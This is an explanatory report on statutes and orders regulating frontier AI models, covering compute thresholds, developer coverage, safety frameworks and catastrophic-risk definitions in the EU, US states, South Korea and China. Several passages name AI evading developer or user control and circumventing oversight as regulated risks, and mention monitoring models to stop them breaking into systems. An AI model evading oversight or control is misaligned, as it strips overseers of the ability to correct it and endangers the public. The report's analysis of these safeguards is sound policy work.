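# Laws for general-purpose and frontier AI models: the duties they impose and the case for acting quickly

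## The laws and orders, and the terms they use

Laws for general-purpose and frontier AI models place duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models, regardless of how anyone later uses them. Governments began writing such rules in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By December 2026, the European Union, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois had passed such statutes, though the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. The US federal government had no such statute. A presidential order with some mandatory duties lasted less than fifteen months, and the federal arrangements of 2026 were voluntary. China also regulates generative AI, but its rules apply to services offered to the public.

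### Why a rule might attach to a model

Most rules about technology concern its uses. A bank that lets software decide who gets a loan is responsible for the decision, and it matters little whose software it bought. South Korea's AI statute partly follows this pattern, listing "high-impact" AI by the setting in which it is used. The list includes systems for loan and hiring decisions, medical devices, drinking water and nuclear facilities, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

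A model is the trained core of an AI product. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The company that trained it can sell access to thousands of other companies, so a law firm's research assistant and a hospital's note-taker may run on the same weights. If the model will readily explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, every product built on it starts with that fault. The developer can inspect the training data and retrain the model, which the firms building on it usually cannot do, and this is a good reason to put the duty on the developer. Those firms' dependence on the developer also explains why model providers must document certain information and supply it to the authorities or to the firms that build on their models, a requirement described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing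 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Some dangers also arise before there is any product. A thief can copy the weights from the developer's servers, and the developer's own staff may use a new model for months to write code, with access to internal systems that no customer has. California's SB 53 covers both cases, which a rule that applied only once a product was sold would miss. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the relevant risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model (*California SB 53*, 2025). The largest developers must also describe how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will circumvent oversight.

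Laws that regulate AI models mostly add to rules about how AI is used. The EU and South Korea put both kinds of rule in a single statute, and California's SB 53 leaves ordinary law on lending and medical devices unchanged. One objection to regulating models is that weights nobody runs harm nobody, and that how dangerous a capability is depends on who has it and where. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a version of this objection in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, saying it did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk environment. The objection would be strong if model rules were meant to replace rules about use.

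### The basic terms

The EU uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many different products. The US state laws use a similar term, "foundation model", for a model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinctive tasks. They define a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In looser use, "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day.

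Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its usual abbreviation, FLOP, is easily confused with FLOPS, which measures a computer's speed in operations per second. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from a Washington think tank, and Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* both mistakenly give the legal thresholds in operations "per second". The thresholds apply to total operations, however quickly they are performed. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^26 operations in a little under four months. One such chip would take about three thousand years, but the law would treat the two models alike. California's count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

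The US state laws call the responsible company a developer and the EU calls it a provider, but the definitions only partly overlap. In California, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so a company can qualify before its model is finished. An EU provider is a person or company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits "person" to individuals and nongovernmental bodies, so a government agency that trained its own model would not be a frontier developer there. All three states put heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

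Deployment is the term most likely to mislead, because California and the EU use it differently. In California, a developer deploys a model when it lets an outside party use, alter or copy it, or build it into other software. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation does not count, and the Illinois text adds research to that exception. A company can therefore send an unreleased model to a testing laboratory without triggering the duties that come with a release. Use by the developer's own staff is not deployment either, although separate duties apply to such use. Under the EU AI Act, a "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a hospital running a diagnostic tool.

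The laws also need a word for the harm they aim to prevent. In California's definition, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
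- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires a single incident, so a model that contributed to sixty deaths in sixty unconnected incidents would fall outside it. A model that repeated dangerous information already available in much the same form from a source such as a library book would also fall outside it.

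The EU's "systemic risk" is wider than California's definition of catastrophe. It covers large-scale harm that stems from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and it sets no minimum number of victims. The European Commission's examples include weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A model used to sway voters on a large scale could pose a systemic risk under EU law but fall well outside California's definition.

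A safety framework is a developer's written procedure for identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. A transparency report is the document a developer must publish when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A critical safety incident is an event serious enough that the US state laws require a report to the authorities, such as a loss of control over a model that causes an injury.

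### The instruments and their legal force

The documents people loosely call AI regulation differ widely in what happens to a company that ignores them. A statute binds until a legislature repeals it or a court blocks it. A US executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can reach private companies only through powers Congress has already granted, and the next president can cancel it with a signature.

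Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to require developers of the largest models to tell the federal government about their training runs and safety tests. Its way of measuring models outlasted the order, and CSIS identifies it as the inspiration for the compute thresholds in the state bills.

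The EU AI Act is binding law in every member state. It regulates many uses of AI and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, and providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. These duties began a year before the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 offers providers one way to show that they comply with the Act.

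California's SB 53 was the first of the American state laws. New York and Illinois then adopted most of its definitions and duties, sometimes word for word. The laws broadly require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act after negotiating changes to it, and an amendment three months later added California's compute and revenue thresholds.

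Lawyers disagree about how uniform the California, New York and Illinois laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's law another unique state standard. The laws' definitions favour the first reading. The best evidence for Wiley's is the reporting deadlines, since New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days. A company could probably comply in all three states by meeting the strictest version of each duty, so the laws impose a lighter burden than three unrelated ones would. All three are also milder than SB 1047. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding proposals failed and those that became law mirrored what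 companies were already doing.

The federal government produced two voluntary instruments in 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order of 2 June, which requires agencies to create a framework for working with developers of "covered frontier models". Developers can choose whether to take part. According to CSIS, the White House had briefly considered government review of models before release, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that, as of August, the administration had no plans to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check what a participating company has agreed to.

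The second instrument is the White House accord of September, formally a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The Chinese state broadcaster's account, 央广网's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), lists four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models and stop them from breaking into technical systems. An internal team is to run these controls and fix what goes wrong, an outside reviewer is to assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board is to check that the company has made the repairs. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.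 Congress has passed none of the bills before it that would go further.

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, so "superintelligence" in a federal document from late 2026 may just mean AI.

| Instrument | Main dates | Legal force in December 2026 | Source for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
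| US Executive Order 14110 | Signed October 2023; revoked January 2025 | Revoked | Executive Order 14148 (revocation) |
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Binding | Article 113 of the Act; European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | Binding | AGORA (signing) |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | Pending, then binding | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
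| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; first duties 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 | Pending, then binding in two stages | Davis Wright Tremaine (start dates) |
| US order on advanced AI innovation and security | Issued 2 June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Morgan Lewis |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | 央广网 |

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers companies in the AI business, including foreign ones whose systems may affect users in Korea. Larger foreign firms without a Korean address must appoint a local representative. As Eichen explains, the Act has three tracks: notices and labels for generative AI, broader duties for high-impact uses, and safety duties for developers of "high-performance" models. A model falls under the safety track only if it reaches the compute threshold,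 is state of the art and could have widespread, significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. Its developer must run a risk management programme throughout the model's life, update its assessments every quarter and use assessors who are independent of the development and marketing teams. It must also report a safety incident to the Ministry of Science and ICT within 24 hours of learning of it, a much shorter deadline than California's general one. Much of this detail comes from non-binding ministry guidelines. Fines are capped at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes a grace period of at least a year in which the ministry will generally neither investigate nor fine, except in cases of serious social harm. Eichen adds that the ministry can still order a company to correct a violation.

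The Korean law was already under revision in late 2026. The National Assembly had passed it by 260 votes to one, and article-by-article work on amendments began in September, according to 이 (2026), in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*. Between 22 June and 3 August, members of the Assembly had introduced nine amendment bills, by the count of 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety, and another would exempt simple AI-assisted edits from the labelling rule. On 6 November the national AI strategy committee settled on a general approach of amending the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, and clarifying companies' present duties before adding to them, as 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The committee made an exception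 for AI misuse that threatens life, bodily safety or basic rights, where it wants fast legislation if existing law is inadequate.

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The Measures are binding and cover anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video, including through a programming interface that other companies build on. They exempt research and internal use if the public is not offered the service, and they set no compute threshold, so a laboratory could train a very large, even dangerous, model and use it in-house without coming under them. Providers must use lawful sources of training data, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for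 personal information where the law requires it, and label generated images and video. They are responsible for illegal content and must stop, remove and report it. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the authorities. Separate labelling rules have applied since September 2025. A broader statute has been under discussion. One proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, is listed as not enacted in AGORA, which collected the text in October 2024. The Measures share some tools with the Western laws, but they mainly regulate the content that services provide to the public.

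### The order in which the duties arise

The nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks that CSIS compared share four duties: keeping a safety framework, assessing risks, reducing them, and publishing at least part of the framework. Developers under the US and EU rules meet these and the less common duties in roughly this order, which the following sections also use. A company first works out whether the law covers it and its model. It then writes a safety framework, assesses the model against it, and may give a government access for testing before release. On release, it publishes what the law requires. After that, it must report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, and it is then subject to outside audits and penalties.

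## Working out whether a model and its developer are covered

The EU and the three US states all start with training compute but set different thresholds, and the states also consider the developer's revenue. The same model can therefore carry heavy duties in the EU but none in California.

### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do and sets no numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers use roughly that many operations to train a model with one billion parameters (weights) on a large amount of data. It raised the threshold from a lower figure in the consultation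 draft after deciding that the smallest models on its reference list, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, were not typical of what the Act was meant to cover.

The criterion has exceptions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations meets it, but is not a general-purpose model if transcribing is all it does well. An unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if it falls below the threshold. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

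To be covered, the company must also place the model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts offering the model as a download, through a cloud service or through a programming interface. It also counts using the model in an internal process, if that process is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the Union.

The heavier EU duties start at 10^25 operations. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and that the model therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model lacks such capabilities or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it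 notifies the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that did nothing while waiting for an answer would already be in breach.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

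### The two tests in the US state laws

The states' threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's. SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal or designation procedures, so California classifies a model as frontier by its training compute, regardless of how capable it is.

The second test for large frontier developers is revenue, which California sets at $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies that meet both tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Companies that rent out chips have no duties under the California and New York laws. According to CSIS, SB 1047 would have placed obligations on them and on auditors.

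Both of SB 53's tests were once broader. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's sponsors responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing foundation models below the compute threshold from its scope. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

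### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans a language model with 300 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. "Active" matters because many recent models use only some of their parameters on any given token, and the idle ones cost almost no computation. The usual approximation is:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

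The 6 comes from the way training works. For every token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the weights. For this model:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25

That is about seven times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 72% of the US threshold. Training on each token takes 1.8 × 10^12 operations, so the model passes 10^25 operations after about 5.6 trillion tokens, about a seventh of the way through the run. The developer cannot wait until then to notify the Commission, because it already knows from its training plan that the model will cross the EU threshold.

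Developers usually follow this first stage, called pretraining, with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Suppose this takes another 4 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.12 × 10^26. SB 53 counts later training, so the model is now a frontier model, although pretraining alone left it well short of the threshold. If the developer intended to use this much compute from the start, it became a frontier developer on the day training began.

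Revenue then decides how much the company must do in California.

| Training compute | Revenue, with affiliates | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 × 10^25 | $400 million or $600 million | General-purpose duties plus systemic-risk duties | No duties for this model |
| 1.12 × 10^26 | $400 million | The same | Basic transparency report; incident reports; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
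| 1.12 × 10^26 | $600 million | The same | All of these, plus a published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, and regular reports to the state on risks from internal use |

A developer with $400 million in revenue whose parent company earns another $200 million belongs in the last row. Both companies would have been in that row under the $100 million threshold in the earlier version of SB 53. Revenue does not affect whether the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

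The model in the example exceeds the state threshold by 12%, and the formula is too rough to be reliable at that margin. It leaves out some of the operations in pretraining, and reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because much of the computing goes into generating attempts rather than adjusting weights. SB 53 counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes both the attempts and the adjustments. A developer this close to the threshold would need records from its own hardware, or could assume that the law applies.

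### When another company modifies the model

Now suppose that the developer stops at 7.2 × 10^25 and releases the weights, and a second company does the reinforcement learning.

Under the EU guidelines, the original developer can train its model further without creating a new one. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the Commission treats everything from the first large pretraining run onwards as one model unless another company significantly modifies it. That company becomes the provider of a new model if it makes a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, says this is judged case by case, but the Commission will generally presume a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training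 compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says this threshold applies only to such downstream companies.

A third of 7.2 × 10^25 is 2.4 × 10^25. At 4 × 10^25, the second company is well above that threshold and becomes a provider. Its documentation only has to cover the changes it made and the new data it used. At 1 × 10^25, it would normally have no provider duties.

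Because the test is a fraction of the original model's training compute, it allows more modification of larger models. A company that modifies a model trained with 10^23 operations becomes a provider after using 3.3 × 10^22. A company modifying the model in the example could use 2 × 10^25, twice the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a model trained from scratch, without triggering the presumption. Few modifiers will come close to one-third, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The Commission wanted most fine-tuning to stay outside the rules. However, compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the danger, since a brief round of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals to help with a weapon. The broader "significant change" standard could in principle cover such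 a case, but the FAQ describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they pass the one-third mark.

Under SB 53, the finished model looks like a frontier model because its training took 1.12 × 10^26 operations in total. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and neither company has. On a plain reading, the model has no frontier developer, so nobody owes the duties. A court might avoid that outcome by counting the original run towards the second company's total, because the law includes that run when a developer modifies "a preceding foundation model". *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* had dealt with fine-tuned models separately, and included a test of whether the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices.

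### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for capability, which is harder to define and much harder to measure in advance. The European Commission decided it could not feasibly list the abilities that make a model general-purpose. It calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one for now, because a single figure reflects both model size and the amount of data, and providers can estimate it fairly easily.

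A bigger advantage is that a developer can do the multiplication above before training starts, when it cannot yet know whether the finished model will be able to find flaws in banking software. A rule meant to protect weights from theft during training, or to give a regulator advance notice of a powerful model, needs a trigger that works before there is anything to test.

Compute is also expensive, so small firms fall outside the law without a written exemption. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden on the industry as a whole is low because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year.

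The experts whom Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 came to a similar view in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They cautioned against thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as its number of employees, because these might miss important companies. They thought training compute might be the "most attractive option", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The legislature adopted a compute threshold but also added a developer-level test. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell would meet the compute threshold but fail the developer-level test, which is the kind of gap the experts had in mind.

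### What a count of training operations misses

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of the yearly reduction, from threefold to sixtyfold. At the low end, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. At the high end, it would take about 1.7 × 10^24 in one year, below even the EU's threshold. Regulators can lower the threshold, as these laws' review clauses allow, but each cut brings in more companies and weakens the argument that the rules burden only a few. If dangerous models eventually need only a small cluster of chips, or a single consumer graphics card, a compute threshold will no longer be workable.

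This objection is about as old as the thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes an earlier critique by the researcher Sara Hooker, who called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A fixed threshold still catches very large training runs, including those of developers that keep scaling up as they become more efficient. It misses developers that use efficiency gains to match last year's frontier models with less compute. That gap is acceptable if the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, but not if it is meant to cover models that could help someone make a pathogen. The pathogen would be just as dangerous if the model were a year out of date.

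Distillation, in which a developer trains a large model and then trains a smaller one to imitate its outputs, creates a second gap. The smaller model keeps much of the ability with a fraction of the compute, and SB 53 does not state whether the larger model's compute counts towards the smaller model's total. Pistillo and Villalobos, as summarised in *Beyond Training* (2026), list other ways to build a highly capable model under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model is in use.

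That last possibility has become more important as developers have built models that reason at length before answering. Letting a model think longer, or try a problem fifty times and keep the best attempt, can produce better results than its training compute would predict. *Beyond Training* finds that every existing regime uses training compute to trigger its duties, and none attaches a duty to the compute used when models run. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that AI systems use about four operations in running for every one in training, and proposes scoring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and running compute.

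The proposal might track ability better, but it would give up the main practical advantage of the present rule, which is that developers know how much computation they will use for training. Customers often choose how much computation a model uses to answer, months after training, so the same model could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. A regulator could instead test what the model can do with a standard amount of computation at the time of use, but that is close to a capability test.

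### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic supplied the best evidence so far that the American line is too high. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. If the figure had excluded later training, that training might have taken the models over the line, as it did for the model in the worked example.

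A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model in any of the three states. SB 53 does not require the company to publish a transparency report when it releases such a model, or to cover the model in its safety framework. The law encourages the company to report serious incidents involving the model but does not require it to. Some of the most capable models of 2026 were apparently below this threshold.

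SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic. One model trained with more than 10^26 operations is enough to bring it under the law, and its revenue is far above $500 million. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, noted that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos, to have used more. But SB 53 ties most of its duties to frontier models, so a company with frontier models can still treat its other models differently. A rival that reached similar capabilities while keeping every model below 10^26 operations would have no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue.

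The EU's lower threshold is harder to avoid. A model would have to fall below a tenth of the American threshold to escape the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission could still designate it.

Kaplan did not publish a figure for each model, so outsiders do not know which Claude models fell below 10^26 operations, whether any fell below 10^25, or whether OpenAI and Google now use as little compute. The Carnegie Endowment relied on outside analysts' estimates when it wrote in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded the threshold. Kaplan now reports that such estimates were typically too high for Claude. California's criteria for reviewing its definitions include whether someone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. Compute does badly on this criterion because, for now, only developers can reliably count the operations.

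### Testing capabilities, or regulating the company

The obvious alternative is to test what a model can do. The US order of June 2026 does this, using a classified benchmark of cyber ability to identify "covered frontier models". Because the benchmark is secret, developers cannot train their models to it and attackers cannot read it for ideas. But the disadvantages are serious. A company cannot work out in advance whether its next model will be covered, and outsiders cannot check whether the test is any good. A hacking benchmark also does not measure what a model can do in biology. And any capability test has to come after at least some training, when the weights already exist and could be stolen.

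AI companies have recently discussed using pretraining loss, a measure between compute and capability. It scores how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, and a lower score is better. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. His proposal concerns the pace of development, not legal coverage, but loss would solve one problem with compute thresholds, because a more efficient training method lowers the loss even when compute stays the same. Kaplan supports sharing the data but warns that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A law based on loss alone would therefore miss much of what makes a model dangerous.

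Duties could also attach to the company and cover everything it builds. Several of the dangers in these laws, such as weak security around weights or careless internal use, come from how a laboratory operates and have little to do with the size of any one training run. Company-wide duties would also close the gap that Kaplan's statement exposed, because a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would be subject to the same safety framework as the company's larger model. California is moving partway in this direction. In November 2026, a state report recommended baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

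Most AI companies will never build anything that could cause a catastrophe, so some filter is necessary. The experts' warning about headcount applies to revenue too. Spending on computing for research and training would be a better filter than sales, because it would include a rich laboratory without a product and exclude a large retailer that fine-tunes a chatbot. Compute is a fairly good way to identify the companies, and the duties would then apply to each company's most capable models, however little compute it used to train them. Someone would still have to decide which models those are, but a company that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities is in a good position to do so.

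## Writing a safety framework and assessing the model against it

California's SB 53, in the text on AGORA, requires every large frontier developer, meaning a company that meets both of the state's tests, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for its frontier models. A developer breaks the law if it ignores its published framework, or if it follows a framework but keeps it secret. The EU instead requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and a written framework is one way to do so.

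### What a California framework must cover

The statute lists ten topics the framework must cover. The most important are capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer thinks a model could contribute to a catastrophe. A threshold for biology might be the ability to guide someone with no laboratory training through producing a known pathogen. The framework must describe how the developer sets its thresholds, how it finds out whether a model has reached one, and what mitigations it then applies. Typical mitigations are training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, and limiting access to vetted customers.

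The developer must also describe how it reviews the test results and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". It therefore needs a procedure for deciding on extensive internal use, even if no customer has seen the model. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors to judge the risks and whether the mitigations work.

The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by outsiders or its own staff. If customers can use a model only over the internet, its weights presumably count as unreleased, since they never leave the company. The framework must also cover how the company follows national and international standards, responds to critical safety incidents, makes sure that staff carry out the procedures, and updates the framework. The company must review it at least once a year.

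The last topic is catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of this risk.

The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic. The statute does not set a threshold or require any particular test or safeguard. A framework that doesn't mention outside assessors would break the law, but one saying that the company hires them only for its largest models would probably comply. A California Assembly committee analysis called the bill "very light-touch". The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further. Before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down completely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

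One argument for letting companies decide what their frameworks contain is that in 2025 nobody in the legislature could have said what score on which biology test should stop a release, and any number written into the statute would have become outdated. The large developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 mainly turned an existing practice into a legal duty. The legislature acknowledged this practice in its findings but added that not all of those developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

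### Which harms count as catastrophic

A framework only has to deal with catastrophic risk, so a company can leave out anything outside the statute's definition of that term. The definition requires both a large enough harm in a single incident and one of three kinds of conduct by the model: giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Future of Privacy Forum instead lists these as alternatives, which would make any evasion of control a catastrophic risk, however little damage it did.

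Because of the condition about human oversight, the definition covers people who misuse a model to build weapons of mass destruction but mostly leaves out people who misuse one to hack. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to break into a hospital group's computers, with a gang member approving each step, and the attack does $2 billion of damage. The clause on cyberattacks would not cover this, because a human was overseeing the model. If the gang had used the same model to make a nerve agent, the weapons clause would apply, since it has no such condition. Companies that take hacking seriously will cover it in their frameworks anyway, but SB 53 does not require them to.

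The risk must also be "foreseeable and material". The statute sets no probability threshold for either word, so one company might dismiss a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a thousand deaths as immaterial, while another might change its release schedule because of it.

The definition then excludes four things:

- Information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, unless the only other source is another foundation model. A developer cannot excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.
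- Lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use.
- Harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model itself did not contribute materially.
- Falls in the value of shares. If a model attacks a bank, destroys $200 million of property and wipes $5 billion off the bank's market value, only the $200 million counts towards the $1 billion.

The exclusion for public information could be read too broadly. A model can collect facts from scattered papers, put them in order and work out why an experiment failed. A company might still argue that its model adds nothing, because most of the facts needed to make a dangerous pathogen have been published. The words "substantially similar form" leave room to reply that the papers alone don't provide the same help.

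### What New York and Illinois change

New York adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk and its ten topics. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the framework requirements as copied, which is nearly right, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. A company that covered internal use in one vague sentence would have a harder time defending it in New York than in California. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. Cooley points out that this office can make rules, a power California did not give its own agency, so it could eventually specify how much detail is enough. A developer that wants to submit internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months needs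 the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to inform the state.

More importantly, New York's amendments of March 2026 removed a limit on deployment before it took effect. The version of the law that Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A court could have applied that test even to a company that had fully complied with its own framework. None of the three state laws now has a similar prohibition. Ordinary negligence law still applies, since all three laws preserve existing rights and remedies. A person injured by a model might use a developer's published framework as evidence of the dangers that the developer knew about.

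The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly goes back to the word "approaches". It requires an outside audit each year. The auditor must report whether the company followed its framework and complied with the rest of the section, and how well its internal controls work, but does not have to judge whether the company's thresholds are sensible.

### The EU's duty to assess and mitigate

Article 55 of the AI Act imposes four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk, as set out in the European Union's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model do things it should refuse to do. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from developing, selling or using the model. It must protect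 the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. It must also report serious incidents.

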